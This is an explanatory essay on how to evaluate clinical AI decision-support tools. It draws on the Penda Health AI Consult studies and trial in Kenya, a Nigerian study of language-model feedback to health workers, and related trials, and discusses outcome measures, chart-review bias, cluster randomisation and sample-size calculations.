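Donabedian calls outcomes "the ultimate validators of the effectiveness and quality of medical care", but warns against using them carelessly. Many things besides medical care affect recovery. Some outcomes take decades to appear, and some are irrelevant, as when researchers count survivors of an illness that disables people but rarely kills them. A poor outcome also doesn't show which step of the care went wrong. Random assignment deals with only the first of these problems, by making the groups being compared similar on average.

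Process measures are quicker than outcome measures, and they help a clinic find what to fix. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) says they are also more sensitive to differences in the quality of care. An editorial, *Assessing the quality of care*, describes how Mant and Hicks compared two fictional hospitals that differed in their use of proven heart-attack treatments. Even under ideal conditions, death rates were a poor guide to quite wide differences in care. But somebody has to define good care before a process can be measured against it, and a process measure is only as good as the evidence that the process improves health.

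### The Penda study

Penda Health runs a chain of affordable clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and complete a supervised internship, provide most of the care. Penda built AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record during a visit. When a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to the model, which returns a green, yellow or red rating. Yellow puts a bell on the screen that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, though they can still leave their decision unchanged.

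*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians at each clinic to receive it. In the analysis, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 didn't, though it ran during the second group's visits without showing them its output. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579.

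To measure quality, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. They didn't know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about one. They scored the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and Korom and colleagues counted a 1 or 2 as a clinically meaningful error. The results below cover the main period, from March onwards. The number needed to treat is the number of visits with the tool needed to prevent an error of that type in one visit. The error rates in the last two columns are approximate and derived from the other figures.

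| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors | Number needed to treat | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits and treatment errors in about 29,000. Both reductions remained when Korom and colleagues accounted for differences between clinics and for the many visits each clinician contributed.

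Installing the software alone did not produce this result. In February, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, the reductions were 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and either could have been due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic and told individual clinicians how they ranked on the share of their visits that ended with a red rating. That share fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it.

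The physicians often disagreed about what was an error. When two of them read the same record, their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference between groups, so it can't easily explain the improvement. But if the physicians shared a preference for fuller notes, that could explain part of it, because the clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones. By the end of the study, their median note was 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group.

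OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the records. It also consulted on the tool's further development, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). Of the study's 18 authors, 17 worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests can bias the results, but people with those interests chose what to measure.

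### What it takes to detect a patient outcome

Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. The result is equally consistent with a worthwhile benefit and with no benefit.

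The study's figures suggest that detecting a change in patient outcomes takes a much larger sample than detecting a change in treatment errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in treatment errors, researchers would need about 750 rated visits in each group. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.8% in the share of patients who don't feel better, they would need about 24,400 answered calls in each group, or about 63,000 visits in each at Penda's response rate. Allowing for repeated visits to the same clinicians would raise both sample sizes. For a later randomised trial at Penda, which NPR covered in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a co-author estimated that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

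The effect on patients is small because most errors in primary care don't change how the patient feels a week later. Someone who gets an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will usually recover as quickly as they would have without it. If clinicians make treatment errors in 7.2 fewer visits per 100, and one such error in ten would have left a patient unwell, the share of unwell patients falls by 0.72 percentage points. To detect that fall from a baseline of 4.3%, researchers would need about 11,500 patients in each group. If only one error in twenty would have left a patient unwell, they would need about 48,000 in each group, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of patients required.

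Waiting a long time for an outcome can be as much of an obstacle to a study as needing a large sample. Treatment for high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, so a follow-up phone call after eight days can't detect its main benefit.

Patients' own reports can also make worse care look better. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines looked for care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. A tool that led clinicians to stop prescribing useless antibiotics might therefore look worse on this measure, at least at first.

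### A second examination of every patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) checked clinicians' decisions against the patient rather than the record, without waiting for outcomes. The study ran at two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The 21 participants were community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and are often the main providers in understaffed public clinics.

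In *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck and colleagues, 2026), a health worker first saw each patient and wrote a note with a full plan, including what to prescribe if a test came back positive. The software sent the note to a language model, which returned advice, and the worker could then revise the plan. The study's registry entry lists the model as the September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini.

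Next, a physician examined the same patient independently, made a separate plan and provided the actual care. Nobody carried out the health worker's plans. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms whom the physician hadn't already tested. They offered the urinary tract infection test only to women and girls aged seven or over, and the anaemia test only to adults. When the results were available, the physician rated the worker's two plans in random order, without knowing which had come after the advice.

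Each patient has a plan from before the advice and one from after it, so the comparison doesn't depend on two groups of clinicians or patients being alike. But anyone who rereads a plan may improve it, and no group revised its plans without advice. This could have made the tool look better than it was.

The study covered 660 visits. Until 25 February, a software fault always presented the original plan first, so Abaluck and colleagues used physicians' ratings only from the 491 later visits. About 450 of these had complete ratings. They used all 660 visits for comparisons that didn't depend on a physician's opinion.

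In response to the model's advice, health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases, their diagnoses in 41% and the tests they ordered in 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the advice had helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the model in 0.5% of visits, but when they left the study, 56% of the workers agreed that it had sometimes made errors. Reporting an error during a visit meant writing an explanation, which may be why they reported so few.

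The physicians had found errors in 64% of the original plans, so there was ample room for improvement. The advice reduced that share by 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missing medicines became slightly less common (down 2.5 points from 38%), as did missing care instructions (down 2.2 points from 41%). The rates of missing and incorrect diagnoses did not change. Tests that the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

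Physicians also estimated how much healthy life the patient would lose under each plan, using a scale with reference errors. For example, the scale assigned a loss of five hours to giving a child an unnecessary antibiotic and 11 weeks to leaving a child's uncomplicated malaria untreated. The share of plans with a very large expected loss fell by about one percentage point. This hints that the advice may prevent a few serious mistakes, but the drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

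### What the laboratory found

The laboratory results provide a check that doesn't rely on anyone's judgment of the plans. In the table below, patients without a condition either tested negative or had none of its symptoms when staff screened them.

| Patients | Tested under the original plan | Tested under the revised plan | Tested under the physician's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 with malaria | 13 | 12 | 9 |
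| 560 without malaria | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| 15 with signs of urinary infection | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 339 without | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| 49 with anaemia | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 400 without anaemia | 37 | 60 | 16 |

The advice spared some patients a pointless malaria test, but it also led health workers to order more tests for the other two conditions, which found only one more case of each. These tests are cheap (the urine test costs about 50 cents), so finding one extra case might justify a dozen negative results. The extra tests were still given to poorly chosen patients, since only one of the 27 added anaemia tests was positive (3.7%), while 11% of all patients with an anaemia result had the condition.

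The one malaria case that dropped out did not result from a mistake by the model. Its output recommended confirming a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug in the plan.

The advice also did not help workers match treatments to conditions. Across the three conditions, the plans had the wrong treatment, or none where the patient needed one, in 7.4% of cases before the advice and about 7.0% after it.

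The table also shows that the physicians ordered no test for 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia. If the model had recommended testing those patients, a comparison with the physicians' plans would have counted its advice as over-testing. A study that relies on bedside examination alone can't show that a tool outperforms the examiner, which is a good reason to add laboratory tests where they exist.

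### How the reviewers came to disagree

Abaluck and colleagues also gave the notes for 59 patients to academic physicians who never met the patients. Two of them reviewed each case, using the treating physician's notes and all the test results. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The on-site physicians' ratings for the same 59 patients showed a drop of less than 4 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

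Abaluck and colleagues had picked cases in which the on-site physician saw great potential harm in the original plan or a large change between the two plans, so the reviewers' approval can't be generalized to all 660 visits. It does show that two sets of physicians can judge the same pairs of plans differently.

Most of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The paper reproduces one example of the model's advice to a health worker, about a patient with a painful leg joint and a reading of 163/107. The advice was to measure the pressure again, start or adjust treatment if it stayed high, examine the joint for swelling and reconsider naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. Someone who reads the note will see a worrying reading and a plan that now addresses it. A physician in the room may also know, for instance, that the patient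 has tablets at home and won't take them.

The academics may still have been right. They had more training and may have given more weight to the risk of strokes and heart attacks years later, while the on-site physicians may have concentrated on the complaint that brought the patient in. Each on-site physician had also just diagnosed the patient and written a plan, and judged the worker's plans by that diagnosis, so a reasonable alternative could easily count as an error. The study can't show whose judgments would have been better for the patients.

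Chart review has a more general weakness, which Donabedian described long before language models existed. When reviewers judge care by the notes, it is unclear whether they are "rating the record or the care provided". A doctor may examine a patient well and write only three words. Another may skip an important question and leave a tidy note that seems complete, because nothing in it shows the reviewer that the question was needed.

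Language models make this problem worse because they are good at making a record complete and consistent. The model works from the note, so it can flag missing follow-up instructions or an abnormal result that the plan doesn't address. A reviewer looks for the same gaps in the same note. Once the clinician fills them, the record scores better even if the clinician has learned nothing new about the patient.

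The Penda results fit this account. The largest improvement, 32%, was in the history and examination, where it is hardest to tell better care from better writing. A clinician who adds a line about the patient's allergies may have just asked about them, or may have asked earlier and only now written down the answer. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment rating and 34% of those that ended with a green one. That suggests the ratings picked up real problems, but the reviewers and the model judged from the same text.

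Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the records. The reduction in treatment errors was 22% by GPT-4.1's ratings and 19% by o3's, compared with 13% by the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate highly. Penda's rankings gave them an extra reason to do so.

Reviewers also found fewer wrong medicines and fewer missing investigations with AI Consult. A changed prescription is more than a change of wording, so we shouldn't conclude that the tool improved only the paperwork. A complete record is valuable too, because the next clinician depends on it. But nobody at Penda examined the patients a second time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better decisions rather than better documentation.

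Researchers have tried to separate the quality of care from the quality of the record. Donabedian describes how Rosenfeld divided reviewers' criticisms into those that poor record-keeping might explain and those it couldn't. In a Michigan study of hospital stays, interviews with the attending physicians changed the verdict in 12.6% of cases. Researchers today could record a sample of consultations and compare what the clinician asked with what the note contains. They could also give the comparison group a checklist that requires complete notes but offers no medical advice. If both groups' scores rose equally, the improvement would have come from more complete notes.

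### The model, the prompt and the missing information

The age of the model is the most obvious other possible cause of the poor result in Nigeria. Both studies used OpenAI models from the second half of 2024, and current ones would probably give better advice. An old model might explain why the advice improved the plans so little, but it can't explain why reviewers and on-site physicians disagreed about the same plans.

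Abaluck and colleagues assessed the quality of the advice by having a newer model, GPT-5, compare each recommendation with the physician's plan. The health workers received an average of 3.8 recommended changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought their plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect.

The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but their choices were only slightly better than chance, so their review filtered out little of the bad advice. They followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their decisions closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have taken them further away. The gap was wider for prescriptions (52% and 35%) and similarly small for laboratory tests (48% and 45%).

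Poor information could also have caused some of the model's errors, since it received only what the worker had recorded. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the worker's account of the symptoms and examination with the physician's, kept the worker's diagnosis and plan, and ran the model again. Helpful recommendations about laboratory tests rose from 37 to 47 per 100 patients, and unhelpful ones fell from 49 to 42. But across all types of advice, the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan. The physicians' notes may have been incomplete too, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much the missing information mattered.

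The prompt may also have affected the results. It limited the model to tests the clinics could perform, called for two or three short sentences and discouraged low-value care. It also classed high blood pressure as a low priority without signs of a severe heart condition. The model often raised high blood pressure anyway, and the academic reviewers saw the greatest benefit for that condition. A prompt that gave it higher priority might have improved the academics' assessments without improving those of the on-site physicians.

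Some features of the study may have limited what any tool could achieve. In a presentation also called *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) point out that the study took place outside the malaria season, and that the health workers were better trained than most and knew nobody would carry out their plans. The workers would ordinarily have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, so many cases were beyond their usual practice.

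The way clinicians received the advice may also explain some of the contrast with Kenya. AI Consult raised its warnings during the visit, before a decision was final, and Penda spent weeks persuading clinicians to respond. The Nigerian workers got one block of text after they had finished a plan. Researchers could find out how much of the contrast comes from the outcome measure by giving a second examination to a random sample of patients whose clinicians use a tool like AI Consult.

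### Matching the outcome to the tool

A second clinician needs to examine only a random sample of patients. A few hundred can be enough to show whether chart reviewers' ratings agree with what that clinician finds at the bedside. The reviewers can then rate many more records, and the researchers will know roughly how far to trust those ratings. For conditions with a good laboratory test, the test is usually the better check, provided that staff also offer it to patients the treating clinician didn't think to test.

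Tools that communicate with patients need different measures. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, another Nigerian study, reviewers judged health workers' answers given with and without help from ChatGPT. The reviewers preferred the assisted answers, and those without clinical training found them especially trustworthy. An answer can sound trustworthy and still lead a sick person to stay home when they need care, so researchers also need to find out what the patient did next.

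The table below lists suitable outcomes for common types of tool, along with an easier measure that could make each tool look better than it is.

| Tool | Suitable outcome | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on diagnosis | Agreement with an independent examination of the same patient, checked by tests where possible; later admissions and missed diagnoses | Chart reviewers' ratings of the note |
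| Advice on which tests to order | Cases found and missed, and negative tests per case found | Number of tests added or cancelled |
| Advice on treatment | Correct treatment of confirmed conditions; recovery, side effects and admissions | Share of recommendations that clinicians accept |
| Record summaries | Important omissions and errors compared with the full record; decisions made from the summary | Readers' ratings of clarity |
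| Ambient scribes | Errors compared with a recording of the visit; clinicians' time and burnout | Length or completeness of the note |
| Draft replies to patients | Whether patients understood the reply and got the care they needed in time | Ratings of empathy, or the share of drafts that clinicians send |
| Chatbots that advise patients where to seek care | Whether patients went to the right place in time | Patient satisfaction, or the chatbot's accuracy without a real user |

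## Running a randomised trial in working clinics

A randomised trial can show whether a tool changes what happens to patients, because random assignment makes the groups with and without it alike on average. These trials are harder to run in a working clinic than with written cases, because clinicians share patients, ask one another for advice and swap shifts.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports one of the first trials to measure whether a clinical language model improves patients' health. The trial tested AI Consult, the tool from the earlier Penda study, at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, 103 clinical officers treated the 9,691 patients in the trial. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical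 advice for the tool but had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

### Whom to randomise

Researchers can randomise patients, clinicians or whole clinics. Randomising patients requires the fewest patients, but each clinician then uses the tool with some patients and not others, and what they learn from it may also help the patients treated without it. Agweyu and colleagues therefore randomised the clinical officers, 52 with AI Consult and 51 without, and kept each officer in the same group throughout.

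Assigning people in batches, such as all the patients one officer sees, is called cluster randomisation. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so another patient from a clinician already in the trial adds less information than a patient from a new one. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if patients who share a clinician are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all have the same result. When each clinician treats *m* patients, the trial needs

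1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

times as many patients as a trial that randomises them individually. This multiplier is the design effect.

The Kenyan analysis included about 91 patients per officer. If *ρ* were 0.01, the design effect would be 1.9 when randomising officers and 6.8 when randomising the 16 clinics, which had about 584 patients each. Under clinic randomisation, the 9,347 patients in the analysis would carry about as much information as 1,370 independent ones.

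Randomising individual patients suits a tool that patients use before they see the clinician. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes a patient's history and writes a referral report. Patients at two hospitals in western China were randomly assigned to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff or go straight to the specialist, and the analysis included 2,069 of them. The same 111 specialists saw patients from all three groups. Specialists who learned from the reports to ask better questions might have asked them of patients in every group, which would have made the groups look more alike.

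### Keeping the advice out of the control group

Contamination occurs when the control group in a trial is exposed to the intervention being tested. In the Kenyan trial, the software showed AI Consult only to officers who had logged in as members of the tool group, but officers in the control group could still ask those colleagues for help. The researchers excluded 306 patients who had been seen by officers from both groups. A configuration error also briefly gave some control officers access to the tool.

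Some of the leakage may have happened before the trial. The earlier Penda study, in which about half the clinicians had the tool, ended four days before this one began. A previous version of the tool had run in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review that Agweyu also led. Some of the control officers had therefore probably used AI Consult for weeks or months and may have kept habits they learned from it.

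Contamination usually shrinks the measured effect, whether the tool helps or harms. Randomising whole clinics would prevent much of it, but the trial would need more patients, as described above. An easier precaution is to ask the control clinicians every few weeks whether they have seen the tool's advice, so that the researchers at least know how large the problem is.

### What the control group gets

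Officers in the Kenyan trial's control group used the same record software with AI Consult switched off, along with their usual sources of information. The trial therefore measured what the tool added to ordinary care at Penda. That care already included regular audits, peer review and feedback. Agweyu and colleagues think the tool might achieve more in clinics that lack them.

In the Chinese hospital trial, specialists received a report for every patient, but the control group's reports gave only age and sex. Specialists rated the chatbot's reports 3.69 out of 5 for coordinating care and the control reports 1.73. The gap is large, but the control reports contained so little information that a low score was to be expected. A one-page form that patients filled in while they waited would have been a more demanding comparison.

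Sometimes the control group also gets the tool. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, analysed 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. All of them consulted the same chatbot, and a random half could watch short instructional videos first. Li and colleagues couldn't include a usual-care group because primary-care doctors were scarce and didn't want to record their consultations. The trial therefore shows that the videos helped people use the chatbot, but not whether the chatbot is better than a village doctor.

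Li and colleagues compared the chatbot's conversations with 110 recorded consultations, and assessors rated the chatbot more highly. But the comparison wasn't randomised, and in 39% of the consultations the clinician also examined the patient, which a chatbot can't do.

A chatbot can be the right control if patients would use one anyway. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues at Google (2026) tested a tool that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. They gave the control group the same Gemini model with minimal instructions, so any difference between the groups came from the tool's structured conversation. It is still unknown how either chatbot compares with a handwritten list of questions.

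### Whom to count

Under intention to treat, researchers analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, so a clinician who ignored every alert still counts in the tool group. Clinicians who use a tool may be more careful, or less experienced, than those who ignore it, so excluding those who ignore it could make the two groups differ in more than access to the tool. Including them also brings the trial closer to ordinary use, because a hospital that buys the tool will have reluctant users too.

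Agweyu and colleagues analysed patients by their officer's group, whatever the officer did with the alerts. This was not a strict intention-to-treat analysis, because they left out the 306 patients who saw officers from both groups, 570 whose officers hadn't consented to take part, and 254 who saw several officers from the same group. Patients who need a second clinician may be sicker than average, so keeping them would have been safer. A per-protocol analysis, which also drops cases where the assignment failed, left out 33 more control patients and gave the same main result.

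Tan and colleagues randomised 5,960 people, of whom 1,656 opened the chatbot, and analysed 802, in what they call a modified intention-to-treat analysis. Leaving out the people who never opened it probably did little harm, because the assigned chatbot couldn't have affected their decision not to open it. The later exclusions are more worrying because people had already opened their assigned chatbot, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Tan and colleagues dropped conversations that were empty, not about health or started from the wrong part of the app, along with some from ineligible people. They kept 46% of the conversations with the structured tool and 37% of those with the control chatbot.

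### How long to follow patients

Research assistants in Kenya telephoned each patient 3 and 14 days after the visit, and kept calling daily if nobody answered. They lost only 90 of the 9,691 patients to follow-up, a much smaller share than in the earlier Penda study, partly because the trial enrolled only patients who were willing to take the calls. Neither the patients nor the callers knew which group the officer was in. Two physicians from a panel of six independently judged each reported event, without knowing the officer's group or seeing the tool's output.

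The outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event, which could be anything from an inappropriate prescription or a missed diagnosis to death. Combining these events gives a trial more events to analyse, but it also gives a harmless wrong prescription the same weight as a death.

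Two weeks of follow-up is sensible for fevers and infections, which 60% of the patients had, but too short for high blood pressure or diabetes. Following everyone for a year would capture more of the benefit, but the clinic would lose touch with more patients, and more of their outcomes would be unrelated to the visit. A trial can keep the short period for its main result and check medical records later for admissions and deaths.

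### When the model changes

As in a silent run, the simplest rule is to leave the tool unchanged until the last patient has finished treatment. If an update can't wait, for instance because it fixes a dangerous fault, the trial can continue. The comparison remains fair because the control group is treated over the same period, but the result becomes an average over two versions of the tool.

If the model is updated during the trial, the researchers should record which version each patient's clinician used, and decide before seeing any results whether to report the versions separately. They will rarely have enough patients to tell the versions' effects apart. If the update comes halfway through, detecting a difference between the two effects takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

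Even a careful report can leave it unclear which version of a model was tested. Agweyu and colleagues say they used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the first patients enrolled on 22 April. Either the model changed during the first weeks or one of the dates is wrong.

In a trial at two emergency departments in San Diego, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, had a language model check whether physicians' care of patients with sepsis met a US federal standard. Physicians in the tool group received feedback soon after the patient went home. Those in the control group received it only if their case was among the 20 a month that the hospitals reported to the government, and then three or four months later. Boussina and colleagues improved the system during the trial as they found mistakes.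 That is normal in quality improvement, but a hospital that copies the final version will have a system that was used for only the later patients in the trial.

### Two answers from the same trial

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 Kenyan patients whose officers had AI Consult (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 whose officers didn't (2.0%). These raw figures make the tool look slightly harmful, but the main analysis gave an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which points towards a benefit.

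The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't. The odds ratio here divides the odds in the group with the tool by the odds in the group without it, so a value below 1 favours the tool. The raw odds ratio was about 1.08. An adjusted odds ratio estimates the ratio between patients who are alike in certain respects, here their clinic and the officer they saw.

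The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The data are therefore consistent with anything from roughly 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds, and don't establish a difference. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, while NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) gave the raw percentages.

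The two answers can differ because the groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At Kawangware, the analysis included 329 patients with the tool and 24 without. At Pipeline it was 90 with and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients had the tool, the tool group will have more failures even if the tool prevents some. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

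| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| A, with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| B, with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic, with an odds ratio of about 0.75. The raw odds ratio for the combined clinics is 1.28, which makes the tool look harmful, because most of its patients were at clinic A, where failures were more common.

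The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide to AI Consult's effect, but it is uncertain because the adjustment is based on very little data. The trial recorded only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic and two per officer. When Agweyu and colleagues estimated the effect at each clinic, 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the tool, but their method pulls each estimate towards the overall average, which makes such agreement more likely.

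Randomising separately within each clinic could have avoided much of the difficulty. Korom and colleagues did this in the earlier Penda study, and it keeps the groups roughly balanced in every clinic. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers in blocks of four, six or eight, which balances the total number of officers in each group but not their distribution among the clinics.

### Notes, costs and red alerts

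The panel's physicians also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. Officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating on each of three measures: appropriateness of the diagnosis, appropriateness of the treatment plan and comprehensiveness of the note. Reviewers in the earlier study also preferred the records of clinicians with the tool.

The trial's checks on particular illnesses found much less. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they checked for it, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. Officers with the tool started treatment in 17% of their new cases, compared with 24% for those without it. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither favours the tool. The tool also didn't clearly change the use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs or the diagnosis of malnutrition. If officers were making much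 better decisions, the trial should have found some improvement in these common conditions. Perhaps the tool helped mainly with other illnesses, or perhaps it improved the notes more than the care, which could also be true of the earlier study.

Antibiotics cost about 15 US cents less per patient with the tool, while running the model cost 4 cents. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. The 4 cents also doesn't include the cost of building the software or training and supporting the staff. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes in each.

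The panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts in detail. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought that 72% of these responses were not clinically justified.

Most of that 72% came from officers who had followed the alerts' advice at least in part. Officers ignored the advice in only 232 cases, so they must have followed some of it in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses. They probably often made one recommended change but skipped another. However, the panel was working from records, and an officer may have had a good reason that nobody wrote down.

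These responses limit the benefit any trial of the tool could find, since advice that officers don't act on can't help a patient. In the earlier study, the effect on errors grew after Penda coached its clinicians and ranked them. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it shows what happens when a clinic provides the tool and lets staff decide whether to use it.

### What the trial can say about safety

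During the trial, 14 patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital. An independent review linked none of these events to the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial can't rule out that the tool nearly doubled the odds of a serious event.

Agweyu and colleagues nevertheless describe the tool as safe in their abstract. They are more careful in their discussion, where they write that the lack of a difference "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence". They did not decide beforehand how much extra harm would be acceptable, or enrol enough patients to rule out anything worse, and they would have needed to do both to establish equivalence.

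In the review of the 2024 version, physicians read 1,469 records and found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those cases, the officer's final notes included the advice. In 118 other cases, the tool led the officer to remove a risk that had been in the original notes. A tool that creates about as many dangers as it removes could easily leave the overall rate of treatment failure unchanged. The tool has since changed. The 4% figure for unsafe red alerts looks better, but it isn't directly comparable because that sample contained only the most serious warnings.

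### Did the trial miss a real benefit?

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, works for PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial. He called the findings "reassuring but also sobering", according to NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre.

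The tool plausibly helps more than the trial could show, because contamination and half-followed advice would both have shrunk the measured effect. The outcome also missed some of what matters. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold until the tool advised checking his heart because his heart rate was raised. He had a congenital heart defect. Without the alert he would have gone home, and he might well have shown no sign of trouble within 14 days.

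The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Its designers planned for treatment failure to fall from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect of software whose advice clinicians are free to ignore. The mistake was in this expected effect, since the control group's failure rate was 2.0%, exactly what the sample size calculation assumed. Agweyu and colleagues nonetheless put some of the blame on a lower failure rate than they had anticipated.

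These arguments are not evidence that the benefit exists, because they could be made even if the tool did nothing. The secondary results on blood pressure, antibiotics and malnutrition also show no sign of a hidden improvement.

### How many patients a trial needs

The number of patients depends on how common the outcome is and how much the tool changes it. If *p*₁ is the failure rate without the tool and *p*₂ the rate with it, a trial that randomises individuals needs about

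*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients in each group. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose the tool cuts treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.6%, a reduction of a fifth. The term in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0157 = 0.0353. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.004² gives about 17,300 patients per group. With 91 patients per clinician and an assumed correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.9, which raises the requirement to about 32,900 per group.

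| Change to detect | Patients per group, randomised individually | Patients per group, 91 per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| Treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 | 32,900 |
| Death or admission from 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 | 104,000 |

The Kenyan trial analysed about 4,650 patients per group, enough to detect a halving of treatment failure. If the true failure rate fell only from 2.0% to 1.6%, the trial had about a 30% chance of detecting the difference, and less than 20% after allowing for clustering.

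Keeping the same clinicians in the trial for longer wouldn't have solved this. As each clinician sees more patients, the number of clinicians needed in each group falls towards *n* × *ρ*, which is 173 in this example, but never below it. Penda had about 51 in each group. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies a lower correlation, of about 0.006, but even that would require nearly 100 clinicians per group. A larger trial has to recruit more clinicians, which usually means including more organisations.

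The correlation can only be guessed until someone measures it. In the San Diego trial it was 0.018, higher than in this example, but it had little effect because each physician treated only about six of the patients, which kept the design effect below 1.1. With 91 patients per clinician, the same correlation would have raised the design effect to 2.6.

Agweyu and colleagues considered extending the trial to measure effects on deaths and admissions. Two outside academics calculated that this would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided against it.

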